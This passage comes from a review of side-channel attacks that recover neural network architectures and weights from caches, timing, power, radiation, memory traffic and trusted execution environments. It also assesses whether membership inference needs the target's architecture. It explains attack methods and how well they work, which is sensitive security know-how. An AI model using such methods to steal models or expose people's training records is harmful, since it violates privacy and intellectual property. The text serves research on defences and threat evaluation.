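The attacker also needed a good deal of preparation. Deng and colleagues first ran many single layers from a public collection of networks, using the same software and type of hardware, to learn what each looked like in the cache. They left VGG-16 and ResNet-18 out of it, but other networks use many of the same layers, so the collection still contained between 92% and 97% of the targets' layers. The attack cannot recognize a layer it has not seen, so it would probably do worse on an unconventional network.

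Matching traces against the collection identified 86.7% of operations. The remaining improvement came from ruling out combinations that were inconsistent with the proving software's known behaviour or had incompatible neighbouring layers.

| | What the attacker needs besides a program on the same processor | What the attack recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Knowledge of the victim's matrix library | A list of candidates, with layer sizes |
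| *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* | The same framework, shared in memory | Number, type and order of layers, but not their sizes |
| Hong and colleagues | The same framework, shared in memory, and for one target the rules of the automated search | The whole architecture of two new designs |
| Liu and colleagues | No shared memory or library | Types and sizes of layers, with some errors |
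| Deng and colleagues | The same proving software and hardware to practise on | Types of layers, most settings and usually the connections |

These results support the second premise for some networks. An attacker on the same processor can usually identify a standard convolutional network, and under favourable conditions can reconstruct a new one. But in most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the whole machine. Yan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used desktop computers, which lack the noise of a busy cloud server.

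### Compressed networks, graphics processors and transformers

Li and colleagues' attacker has to know the compression settings as well as the architecture, but none of these cache attacks recovers those settings. Deng and colleagues write that identifying pruned weights or recovering quantized values would require a different kind of analysis. This fits the earlier finding that a framework multiplies matrices the same way whatever numbers they contain. If pruning sets a weight to zero, ordinary software still multiplies by it, so the sequence of operations does not change.

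TeleSparse uses sparsity to speed up its proofs, which made its traces vary more. In these experiments, the variation seems only to have made the architecture harder to recover, though software that skips zeros might leak more.

Most of the experiments also ran the victim's network on a general-purpose processor, whereas many networks now run on graphics processors. Counting blocks does not work on those networks, because the main processor no longer does the multiplication. Watching function calls may still work, since Hong and colleagues report that the attacker can observe the same sequence of operations in the main processor's cache even when a graphics processor does the arithmetic. Compiled networks would not necessarily leave this trace.

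Graphics processors also have caches that can leak information. According to SC Media's *Novel multi GPU targeted side channel attacks examined*, researchers used one graphics processor in an NVIDIA DGX-1 server to observe another's cache activity and identify the application the second was running. Identifying an application is much easier than recovering the sizes of a network's layers.

The targets have changed little since 2018. Deng and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and VGG-16, both image classifiers like those used in the first attacks. This narrow range is less of a problem for membership inference, because Li and colleagues also ran their main experiments on image classifiers. A hospital could easily choose one of these networks to read X-rays. But these attacks provide little evidence about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

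No published cache attack seems to recover a transformer's architecture. Transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications, though, so there is no obvious reason why the principle should not apply to one running on an ordinary processor. Cache attacks on language models have targeted the text instead. *I Know What You Said* (2025) and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) both describe attacks that reconstruct what a language model has written when the attacker can run a program on the same computer.

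Such attacks can expose a user's private conversation, which may be more damaging than exposing the model's design, but they do not help an attacker train shadow models. The closest result for transformers is *Energon* (2025), whose method infers architectural details from a GPU's power use and temperature.

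## What timing, power, radiation and memory traffic reveal

Besides the cache, attackers have used a network's running time, memory traffic, radiation and power use. Some of these attacks recover nearly the whole architecture, others recover only the number of layers, and a few recover weights.

### Total running time

A network computes its layers one after another, so a network with more layers usually takes longer to answer. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) uses this to estimate the number of layers, or depth, of a hidden network. The attacker times 100 networks of known depth on the same kind of processor as the target's and fits a statistical model that predicts depth from running time. The attacker then queries the target, averages its response times and applies the model. This requires less access than any cache attack because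 the attacker only sends queries, but they must know which processor the target runs on.

The researchers tried the attack on three VGG-style image classifiers, with 9, 11 and 13 layers, running on an Intel server processor. Their best model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers. They report the right depth for all three, but only because they always rounded up. Ordinary rounding would have made the second network one layer too shallow. On the attacker's own collection of networks, this model's typical error was about two layers.

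Running time also depends on layer width. Duddu and colleagues measured 0.86 seconds for one version of VGG-16 but 0.55 seconds for one version of VGG-19, which has three more layers. They ran their experiments on a local machine. Over the internet, varying network delays would blur the timings. The researchers give a formula for subtracting these delays but don't test it.

Depth alone does not give the attacker a usable network, so the attack also ran an automatic search, which trained 50 networks of the estimated depth to imitate the target's answers. The best imitation of each target came within five percentage points of the target's accuracy but had quite a different shape. The smallest target had 309,290 weights and its imitation had 535,114. The attack recovered the number of layers and produced a working substitute, but did not recover the architecture.

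Training these candidates requires data. In their survey of model stealing, Oliynyk and colleagues interpret this attack as needing membership inference first, to obtain data for judging the candidate architectures. Normally the attacker learns the architecture first and infers membership afterwards.

The paper supports that reading only in part. Its attacker starts without the training data but knows what kind of data it was. The attacker can rebuild the data by membership inference, querying the target with many records of that kind and keeping those on which it is most confident, since these are probably members. Alternatively, the attacker can train a second network to generate records like the originals. Duddu and colleagues say that either method will do, so membership inference is optional. Their evaluation tests neither method and uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of small labelled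 images. In their introduction, they also present membership inference as something an attacker can do after learning the architecture.

The two uses are compatible, because the early one only compares the target's confidence with a threshold, which doesn't require knowing the architecture. But an attacker who could reliably identify members at that stage would not need to extract the architecture to identify them. If the early step is unreliable, the attacker could probably skip it and train the candidates on any similar records, since the target supplies the labels.

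### Memory traffic

Some devices run neural networks on accelerators, chips designed for the job. An accelerator can hold only a little data, so it keeps the weights and each layer's results in separate memory chips. Someone who can monitor the connection between the accelerator and this memory learns which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, and when, even if the data is encrypted. The accelerator writes one layer's results and then reads them back as the next layer's input, so the observer can tell where one layer ends and the next begins. The amount of data shows how large the results were.

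Hua and colleagues presented such an attack in 2018. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, describe it as the first to reverse-engineer convolutional networks from memory and timing leaks, and say that it recovered AlexNet and SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier. They also note that the attack relied on a hardware Trojan, a circuit the researchers had deliberately added to measure the leak, and that part of it required the network's original training data.

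Hua and colleagues needed the training data because the memory traffic fitted several structures. They trained the candidates briefly and compared their accuracy to see which were plausible. Anyone who holds the training data already knows whose records are in it, so they have no need for membership inference. An attacker without it might be able to rank the candidates with similar data. The attack also recovered some information about weights, but only from accelerators that reduce memory traffic by leaving out zeros.

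Many accelerators now reuse data already on the chip, which makes the remaining traffic harder to interpret. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) adapts the attack to these chips. Layers with different shapes can produce the same traffic, so for pooling layers the method assumes typical settings. It should therefore work best on conventional networks.

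### Radiation and power use

A circuit draws slightly different amounts of power depending on what it computes, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic radiation. To measure either one precisely, an attacker normally needs special equipment and has to be close to the device.

Batina and colleagues measured two microcontrollers, small processors for embedded devices that do multiplications one at a time. If such a chip ran the toy network from the first section, the trace would show two similar stretches of four multiplications, one for each neuron in the middle layer, then two stretches of two multiplications for the outputs. Activation functions take different amounts of time, which helps identify them.

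In this way the researchers recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, the activation functions and the weights. They needed to know some of the network's inputs, but nothing about its training data. The 2018 preprint focuses on power use. The published version, *CSI NN* (2019), uses timing and radiation and covers convolutional networks as well as simple fully connected ones.

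This attack is one of the few to recover both architecture and weights, but the networks were small. Larger chips are harder to read because they do many calculations at once. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that use power, radiation or timing, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note that an attacker often cannot simply count the layers of a network on a graphics processor.

Attackers can instead train a classifier to recognize the patterns. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Maia and colleagues used radiation from a high-end graphics processor to identify the architectures of 64 large networks. That attack needed a probe near the processor and did not determine the number of filters in a convolutional layer or the output size of a fully connected one.

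Horváth and colleagues found that every architecture attack they reviewed assumes a common type of network. All of the attacks assume square filters, for example. To see what happens when a filter isn't square, they ran a 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter over a 224×224 image on a commercial accelerator. Each filter has four weights, and by their formula the 1×4 filter requires about 198,000 multiplications and the 2×2 filter about 199,000.

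The two traces looked very similar, so an attacker who considered only square filters could easily choose the wrong filter, and the reconstruction would fail. The timing differed slightly, and an attacker who had recorded traces of both shapes beforehand could use that difference. These methods can therefore cover more designs than their inventors allowed for, but only designs the attacker has thought to include.

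### Shared processors in the cloud

A cloud tenant cannot put a probe next to the provider's chips, and has to rely on whatever the shared hardware exposes to software.

A graphics processor shared by several tenants may run their programs in turn. Switching from one program to another causes delays that depend partly on what the other program was doing. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, *Leaky DNN* used these delays to recover details of a network's architecture, including the dimensions of its layers. The attacker has to be running a program on the same graphics processor at the same time, so the attack does not threaten a customer who rents the whole processor. It works against networks on graphics processors, where counting blocks in the main processor's cache would fail.

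Gao and colleagues used power readings to attack neural networks running on ordinary processors. Intel and AMD processors estimate their own energy use so that software can manage it. After earlier research showed that these estimates leak secrets, operating systems hid them from ordinary users. Docker packages programs in containers so that many can run separately on one machine, and Gao and colleagues found that the estimates were still visible from inside a container. An attacker in one container could therefore track the machine's power use while it ran a victim's network in another.

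The readings came only about a thousand times a second, too slowly to show clear boundaries between layers. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to interpret them, using 50,000 power traces from 10,000 architectures. One network divides a trace into layers and identifies their types, and others estimate each layer's settings. The number of filters can be inferred from the length of a layer's stretch of the trace, because more filters mean more multiplications, which take longer.

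The attack needed only one trace for each of 1,152 test architectures, none of which it had seen in training and some of which were as deep as ResNet-152. It recovered the layer sequences with 99.75% accuracy, or about one wrong layer in 400, measured by how many changes would turn the recovered sequence into the true one. For the layer settings, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 99.60%. The attack does not recover weights.

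This is far better than any published cache result on so many networks. The test architectures were new, but they probably resembled the training ones, since Gao and colleagues built their collection from popular families of networks. The results may not apply to unconventional designs.

The leak was also partly fixable in software. The researchers reported it to Docker in July 2023, and Docker's security team acknowledged it and prepared a fix. However, the researchers also read the same kind of energy figures from a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud. They then repeated the attack using the processor's clock frequency, which changes with workload and is visible to ordinary users, and got similar accuracy.

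Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can steal the architecture, and DeepTheft is one of the two papers they cite for this. DeepTheft supports the assumption well, but only if the attacker has a container on the same machine, the network runs on an ordinary processor and its design is conventional.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

The operator of a machine with a trusted execution environment still controls the operating system. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this control is enough to recover the architecture of a network inside Intel's SGX. Earlier attacks on trusted execution environments mostly targeted weights and assumed the attacker already knew the architecture.

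The operating system can repeatedly interrupt a protected program and measure how long each small step takes. A single measurement is not very informative because many instructions take about the same time, but a long series forms a recognizable pattern. A system trained on these patterns can tell which function of the machine-learning library is running. The order of the functions reveals the types of layers, and the number of repetitions within them reveals many of the sizes.

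On 100 randomly generated networks, the attack recovered an average of 97.3% of the architecture's components with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime, the three libraries tested. It always found the right number of layers. The worst individual results were much lower, at 65.5% for one network on ONNX Runtime, and the attack often got the sizes of pooling windows wrong.

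The attacker has to know which library and version the victim used and have a copy of the program to analyze. The test networks came from the same random generator as the training networks. The attack also recovered two small, well-known classifiers that did not follow the generator's rules, LeNet and VGG-7, with a few errors. The experiments ran on a desktop computer set up to reduce noise, but an attacker who controls the operating system could do much the same.

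Park and colleagues also tested whether the recovered architecture helps with evasion, which means altering an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. An attacker can design the alterations on their own model and hope that they also fool the target. Alterations designed on the reconstructed LeNet fooled the real one 57.8% of the time, compared with at most 34.0% for those designed on other well-known architectures. For VGG-7, the figures were 83.4% and 46.0%.

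A matching architecture therefore helped considerably with evasion. Park and colleagues mention membership inference as another possible use but did not test it. The evasion result does not show whether a matching architecture would help there, because evasion requires two networks to make the same mistakes on altered images, while shadow models have to reproduce the difference between how the target treats members and non-members.

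| | What the attacker needs | Hardware in the experiments | What the attack recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Queries, and a processor like the target's | Intel server processor | Number of layers |
| Hua and colleagues | A view of the traffic between chip and memory | Accelerator | Structure of two networks, and some information about weights |
| Batina and colleagues | A probe at the device | Two microcontrollers | Architecture and weights of small networks |
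| *Leaky DNN* | A program on the same graphics processor | Shared graphics processor | Details of the architecture, including layer dimensions |
| Gao and colleagues | A container on the same machine | Intel processor | Almost all layers and their settings |
| Park and colleagues | Control of the operating system | Intel processor with SGX | 94% to 97% of the architecture on average |

### Why weights are harder to recover

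A network's architecture consists of a few facts about each layer, while its weights may number in the millions. They also leak differently, because the architecture determines which operations run, in what order and how often, while the weights affect only the numbers inside those operations. The weights therefore show up as tiny variations in power or radiation.

Researchers picked out these variations with correlation power analysis, a method borrowed from attacks on encryption. Suppose the attacker knows the toy network's inputs and wants its first weight, 1.270, which multiplies the patient's age. For each value the weight could have, they calculate the results the processor would get for many different patients and estimate how much power it would use. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

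This works only if the attacker knows which multiplication is happening when, which requires knowing the architecture. Horváth and colleagues found that every weight-extraction attack in their review either recovered the architecture first or assumed it, and that most of the demonstrations recovered a single 3×3 filter, or nine weights.

Extending this to a whole network is difficult because the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the weights already estimated, so errors accumulate. Horváth and colleagues simulated these errors by adding noise to the weights of several image classifiers. MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, needed extracted weights with a 99.94% correlation to the real ones to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. The best extraction they knew of reached a correlation of 99.75%.

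*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who knows the architecture and measures the leak without noise, a much better position than any real attacker's. This attacker needs fewer than ten measurements to recover a key of AES, a standard encryption method, but could not recover all the weights of an eight-layer image classifier exactly, even with 150,000. Two of the researchers, Batina and Horváth, had designed weight-extraction attacks themselves, which makes their doubts about such attacks more persuasive.

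One reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so two slightly different weights can give the same result. If a computer kept only three digits, adding either 0.603 or 0.604 to 250 would give 251, and no measurement of the sum could distinguish them. The other reason is that the method needs varied data to tell the candidate weights apart, and a classifier's deeper layers handle less varied data because the network gradually reduces a detailed image to a single label.

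Earlier experiments may also have been misleading, because some attacked untrained networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that such networks behave very differently from trained ones, and that extraction from them failed in the deeper layers.

An attacker who only wants a copy that classifies as accurately as the original has an easier task. In the noise-free simulation, this took 5,000 measurements for the eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. Even a small amount of noise could require a hundred times as many measurements. At a realistic noise level, the eight-layer network's first layer alone took more than ten million.

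Weights would be more useful than an architecture for membership inference, since any information a model retains about its training data is in its weights. Horváth and colleagues write that attackers can use extracted weights directly for membership inference. They describe using an extracted architecture for evasion, for copying a model's behaviour and perhaps for corrupting its training data. Of the attack papers they reviewed, only Maia and colleagues' discussed its result as a step towards another attack, which was also evasion.

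It is less clear whether an approximate copy of the weights would help. Membership inference depends on small differences in how a network treats individual records, and a copy could match the original's accuracy without reproducing those differences. Qaiss and colleagues evaluated their approximate copies on other measures, such as accuracy and usefulness for evasion.

### Language models on graphics processors

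The newest experiments on graphics processors recover a network's weights when its architecture is already known. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots, while it ran a two-layer convolutional network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

Earlier attacks on graphics processors targeted their general-purpose circuits, but this one targeted Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern networks. It also needed fewer measurements, because the researchers modelled the power use of many simultaneous calculations together and combined measurements from several moments when the processor used the same weight. They simplified the task, however, by choosing inputs that made each result depend on one unknown weight at a time.

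They then tried Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. This time they placed the antenna a metre away, behind a sheet of glass. They assumed the attacker already knew the first seven weights in each of three matrices and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

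This shows that information about weights can leak through the air, but the attack determined only one weight out of a billion, with a lot of help. The researchers say that exploiting the leak from a distance is not yet practical. The radiation also revealed how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model was generating, which tells an attacker something about how people use the model but nothing about its training data.

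An attacker might not need all billion weights. Companies often adapt a public language model with LoRA, which changes only a small share of the weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who can download the public model needs only the changed ones. If a hospital adapted a model this way to its patients' notes, only those weights would depend on the notes. The architecture would already be public, so a side channel would be useful only for recovering weights, which is harder than recovering the architecture.

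## Does membership inference need the right architecture?

An attacker with suitable access to the hardware can often learn a hidden architecture, but this helps them find members only if shadow models work better when they share the target's architecture. Yan and colleagues claimed that membership inference requires the right architecture, but supported this only with reasoning. Other researchers have tested the claim by giving shadow models a different architecture from the target's.

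### How a pattern carries over from shadow model to target

An attacker uses shadow models to learn how confidence differs between members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues apply one general pattern to every record, while the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues fits a separate pair of bell curves to each. Suppose the shadow models give a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of about 73% if they trained without the patient's record and 98% if they trained with it. LiRA converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. On this scale, 73% is about 1 and 98% is about 4. Suppose also that both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

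The attacker now queries the target, which gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 95%, or 2.9 on the new scale. At this point, the curve for members is 3.8 times as high as the curve for non-members, so this output is 3.8 times as likely if the patient was a member.

The offline version of LiRA uses only shadow models trained without the record, and flags the record if the target's confidence on it is improbably high for a non-member. This version takes less compute because the attacker doesn't have to train new models for each new record. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most a fifth lower than that of the full attack.

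If the attacker uses the wrong architecture, the curves may be in the wrong place. Suppose it produces less confident models, which give the diagnosis 50% without the record and 95% with it. The target's 95% now falls almost exactly at the center of the members' curve, and the ratio rises from 3.8 to 76. This makes the evidence that the patient was a member look twenty times as strong, even though the target has not changed.

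*GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores that several image classifiers gave to the correct class and found notable differences between architectures.

If the shadow models were less confident than the target by the same amount on every record, the attacker could correct the error by testing the attack on records known not to be in the training data and raising the threshold when it flagged too many. A mismatch does more harm when different records are hard for the two architectures. If a blurred X-ray is easy for the target but hard for the shadow models, the attacker will wrongly conclude that it was in the training data. But a blurred X-ray is probably hard for most networks, so shadow models with the wrong architecture may still give a good idea of how hard each record is.

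### Knowing the architecture and matching it

Shokri and colleagues attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's services without knowing their architecture. They trained their shadow models with the same service as the target. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's.

This shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the architecture, but not that the attack works when the shadow models' architecture differs from the target's. A service that receives similar data from two customers may well build similar models for them, so the shadow models could match the target without the attacker knowing its architecture.

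In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the shadow model's architecture needs to match the target's. On a dataset of shopping records, a shadow model with the target's architecture gave a precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of 89% and a recall (the share of members that the attack flags) of 86%. Halving the number of neurons in the shadow model's hidden layer, along with two training settings, gave 86% and 83%. Doubling them instead gave 82% and 80%.

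Shadow models of a completely different kind from the target worked less well. Salem and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as a shadow model for a neural network and called the results "not very promising". They therefore trained three shadow models on the same data (a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression, a simpler statistical model) and pooled their outputs to train one attack classifier.

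| Target | Precision and recall with a matching shadow model | Precision and recall with all three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86%, 86% | 88%, 85% |
| Logistic regression | 90%, 88% | 90%, 88% |
| Random forest | 100%, 100% | 94%, 93% |

Yan and colleagues worried that wrong candidates would lower the attack's accuracy. In this experiment, two of the three shadow models were always of the wrong kind, and the attack lost little or no accuracy. A cache attack can leave hundreds of candidates, far more than the three here, but an attacker who expects one of a few standard networks also has only a few candidates.

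Salem and colleagues also trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The attack had 94% precision and 93% recall, compared with 95% for both when the shadow model was trained on similar images. This works because the attack uses only the three highest probabilities in each confidence vector, which are similar for members of the two datasets. It failed for some pairs of datasets.

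These targets were unusually easy to attack. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, a gap so large that even a crude pattern reveals it. On a dataset where the gap was only two points, the attack's precision and recall were both around 50%.

An attack can also score well on these measures while wrongly flagging many non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack with 95% precision and recall wrongly flags 5% of non-members, fifty times as many as the 0.1% standard allows. Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack by Shokri and colleagues on a more accurate image classifier and got a TPR of only 0.3% at 0.1% FPR. A mismatch can't make an attack this weak much worse, so tests with stronger attacks are more informative.

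### Mismatched architectures at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with three simple convolutional networks of different sizes and three Wide ResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer. The attack worked best when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but a similar one, such as a Wide ResNet of a slightly different width, worked almost as well.

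They then attacked publicly available models that someone else had trained. Against a ResNet-34, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 5% with ResNet-34 shadow models and 4% with either ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. In the region from the first section, where 10,000 of 100,000 patients are members, an attacker using the right architecture would identify 500 members, and one using a closely related architecture would identify 400. Either attack would wrongly flag 90 non-members. The difference matters to the extra 100 patients, but it is too small to say that the attack requires the right architecture.

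The shadow models trained on images from a collection of 60,000 that included the target's whole training set, which gave the attacker an advantage. This probably did not affect the result much, because in a separate test LiRA did just as well when the attacker's images came from the same source as the target's but did not overlap with them.

Galichin and colleagues tested a larger mismatch. They attacked a ResNet-34 using either ResNet-34 shadow models or VGG16 ones, which have no shortcuts between layers. They ran four attacks on three image datasets, with 128 shadow models each time. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR, first with the right architecture and then with the wrong one.

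| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, offline version | 2.3%, 3.2% | 9.1%, 6.6% | 3.2%, 3.9% |
| Difficulty calibration | 1.6%, 1.3% | 3.7%, 1.8% | 2.9%, 2.0% |
| Canary | 2.3%, 1.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% | 4.1%, 3.0% |
| GLiRA | 6.1%, 4.7% | 17.6%, 14.7% | 5.0%, 4.9% |

Difficulty calibration compares the target's loss on a record with the shadow models' average loss. Canary alters the record before querying the target to make members easier to tell from non-members. Galichin and colleagues propose an attack called GLiRA.

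On CIFAR-100, the four attacks found 17% to 51% fewer members with the wrong architecture. On the other two datasets, LiRA did slightly better with the wrong architecture. This could be chance, since the rates are low and the results table has no margins of error.

In Galichin and colleagues' experiments, the attack kept about half of its success even with the worst architecture mismatch. This doesn't support their claim that not knowing the architecture makes membership inference "barely feasible in practice". An attacker would also gain more from a better method than from the right architecture. On CIFAR-100, GLiRA found 14.7% of members with the wrong architecture, while the best of the other attacks found 11.0% with the right one.

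GLiRA does well because it directly trains its shadow models to resemble the target. It uses knowledge distillation, training each shadow model to reproduce the target's outputs on the attacker's images, so the shadow model picks up some of the target's behavior whatever its own architecture. The attacker needs the target's full confidence vector for tens of thousands of images. Collecting these costs money if the service charges per query, and Salem and colleagues note that so many queries might alert the provider.

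Two other papers reported similar results. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) describes an attack that also uses distillation to estimate how the target's loss on a record changed during training. The attack worked about as well with an architecture from the same family as with the target's own, and worse with a completely different one.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that its attack performed notably worse when the mismatch involved MobileNetV2. The researchers attribute this to MobileNetV2's unusual structure, in which the number of channels, or separate maps of the image, grows and then shrinks within the network. The other three architectures they tested do the opposite.

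In both papers, the new attack beat older attacks even when it used the wrong architecture and they used the right one. Researchers testing their own method have a reason to choose favourable comparisons, but three independent papers found the same thing.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, found that LiRA does well when the shadow models are at least as complex as the target, but that its success "drops precipitously" when they are simpler. This seems to conflict with the result for ResNet-34, where the simpler ResNet-18 did only one percentage point worse, but that is probably because ResNet-18 is only a little simpler, and much simpler models do worse. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could therefore reduce the risk of a weak attack by choosing a large architecture for the shadow models.

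More recent work does not show how much the architecture matters on its own. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that every attack it tested did worse under a mismatch, but the researchers changed the architecture, the training algorithm and the share of the data used for training together.

Many researchers still give their shadow models the target's architecture. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons: attackers can easily guess a standard architecture, a privacy test should consider the worst case, and a match ensures that any difference in the results comes from the defence being tested. None of these reasons is that the attack would fail without a match. Li and colleagues could have justified their assumption in the same way, without citing side channels. *Membership Inference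 Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) assumed that the attacker did not know the architecture at all.

### Comparing a record with other records

Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, which works with one or two by also comparing the record being tested with other records from the same population.

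For each record, RMIA divides the target's confidence in the correct class by the average confidence of the shadow models. A high ratio means the target is unusually confident about that record. The attack then computes the same ratio for many other records, nearly all of which are non-members. The record's score is the fraction of these records whose ratios are lower than its own by a set margin.

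This should make RMIA less sensitive to shadow models with the wrong architecture. If the shadow models are less confident than the target on every record, the ratio rises for both the patient's record and the records it is compared with, so much of the error cancels.

The results fit this explanation. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked a small Wide ResNet using two shadow models, whose architecture they varied. Every attack worked best when the shadow models were similar to the target, but RMIA's lead in AUC over the other attacks grew by up to three percentage points when the shadow models were dissimilar.

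### Data and training methods matter more

An attacker who matches the target's architecture may still guess other training details wrong, and some of these mistakes weaken the attack more than a wrong architecture does. Carlini and colleagues varied the attacker's guesses about the target's architecture, training algorithm and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or slightly shifted ones). Guessing the augmentation correctly had the largest effect on the attack, while the training algorithm hardly mattered.

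A side channel on the deployed model would not reveal the augmentation, because the altered copies exist only during training and the model performs the same operations whether or not its owner used them.

The attacker's data can matter even more. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with RMIA, using four shadow models trained on either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes many of its images from another source. With the CINIC-10 shadow models, the AUC fell from 71.0% to 66.8%, and the TPR at 0.01% FPR fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. This drop in TPR is much larger than any caused by architecture mismatch in the experiments by Galichin and colleagues, though they measured TPR at the usual, less strict 0.1% FPR.

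Shadow models can fail altogether if the attacker has no examples of a class, even if the attacker knows the target's architecture. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) removed one class at a time from the shadow models' training data. A model that has never seen a class gives it a probability of about zero, so any higher confidence from the target looks like evidence of membership, and the attack flags many non-members. An attacker who wants to know whether somebody was in a rare-disease dataset may have this problem, because records of other people with the disease are hard to get.

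### Attacks that do not imitate the target

Some attacks use no shadow models, so the attacker does not need to know the target's architecture. One is the simple loss threshold. Salem and colleagues describe another for attackers who do not know the record's correct label, which flags a record as a member if the target's highest probability is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker measures the target's confidence on random inputs, which are certainly not members. The AUC was above 80% on several datasets, although many of these targets overfitted badly.

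Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested the loss threshold on four image datasets. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it again did no better than guessing, with a true-positive rate of 0.01% on each.

Bertran and colleagues give each record its own threshold without using shadow models. They query the target with many records that were probably not in its training data, and note its confidence in the correct class for each. They then train a single model to predict a threshold from the record alone, set at a confidence level that the target would rarely exceed for similar non-members. If "rarely" means one time in a thousand, the attack should have an FPR of about 0.1%. This model can have any architecture, since it only has to predict the target's confidence.

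In tests on ImageNet, a large image collection, the attack outperformed LiRA at every false-positive rate while using far less computation. On CIFAR-10, which is much smaller, it did worse than shadow-model attacks.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues later tested it against RMIA. At 0.01% FPR, it found 0.06% to 0.35% of members on the four datasets, while RMIA with four shadow models found 0.45% to 7.05%. Attackers can therefore do without knowing the architecture, but they usually find fewer members that way. This comparison comes from RMIA's developers, though Bertran and colleagues also found that shadow models did better on small datasets.

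### Some architectures leak more than others

The target's architecture also affects how much the target leaks, regardless of what the attacker knows about that architecture. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, both among simple convolutional networks and among Wide ResNets, and that a ResNet-18 leaked more than a MobileNetV2. Some equally overfitted models differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack could identify, and more accurate models tended to leak more.

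Comparing attacks on different targets can make a matching architecture seem to help more than it does. Suppose an attacker with ResNet-18 shadow models does better against a ResNet-18 than against a MobileNetV2. The match might explain this, but the ResNet-18 might also leak more. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to attack the same target with different shadow models, as Carlini and colleagues did for a ResNet-34 target and Galichin and colleagues did for ResNet-34 and VGG16 targets.

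A side channel could still help an attacker choose between targets. If two hospitals use similar classifiers but one classifier is much larger, it is probably the better target. However, the attacker has to observe both machines, and model size is a weak guide to vulnerability when the training method also has a large effect.

The hospital's choice of architecture might matter more than keeping it secret, since a smaller network would leak less even to an attacker who knew its exact architecture. The smaller network might also diagnose less accurately.

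### Language models

Knowing the architecture cannot help much if membership inference is weak even when the attacker knows the architecture perfectly. This appears to be true for most of the text that large language models train on.

Carlini and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about half a million sentences and attacked it with 256 shadow models of the same architecture. The TPR was 1.4% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 8.4% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 27.6% for the CIFAR-100 one. In the region with 10,000 members, this attack would correctly flag 140 people and wrongly flag 90. Guessing would give a TPR of 0.1%, so knowing the architecture could add at most 1.3 percentage points.

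That model was also easier to attack than a commercial one would be, because it was trained on the same text 20 times. Developers of large models use far more text and train on most of it only once or a few times, so each sentence has less influence on the weights. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, and gave the combination of large datasets and few passes as one reason.

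Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many shadow models to run LiRA against GPT-2-style models with up to a billion weights. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 70% in realistic conditions.

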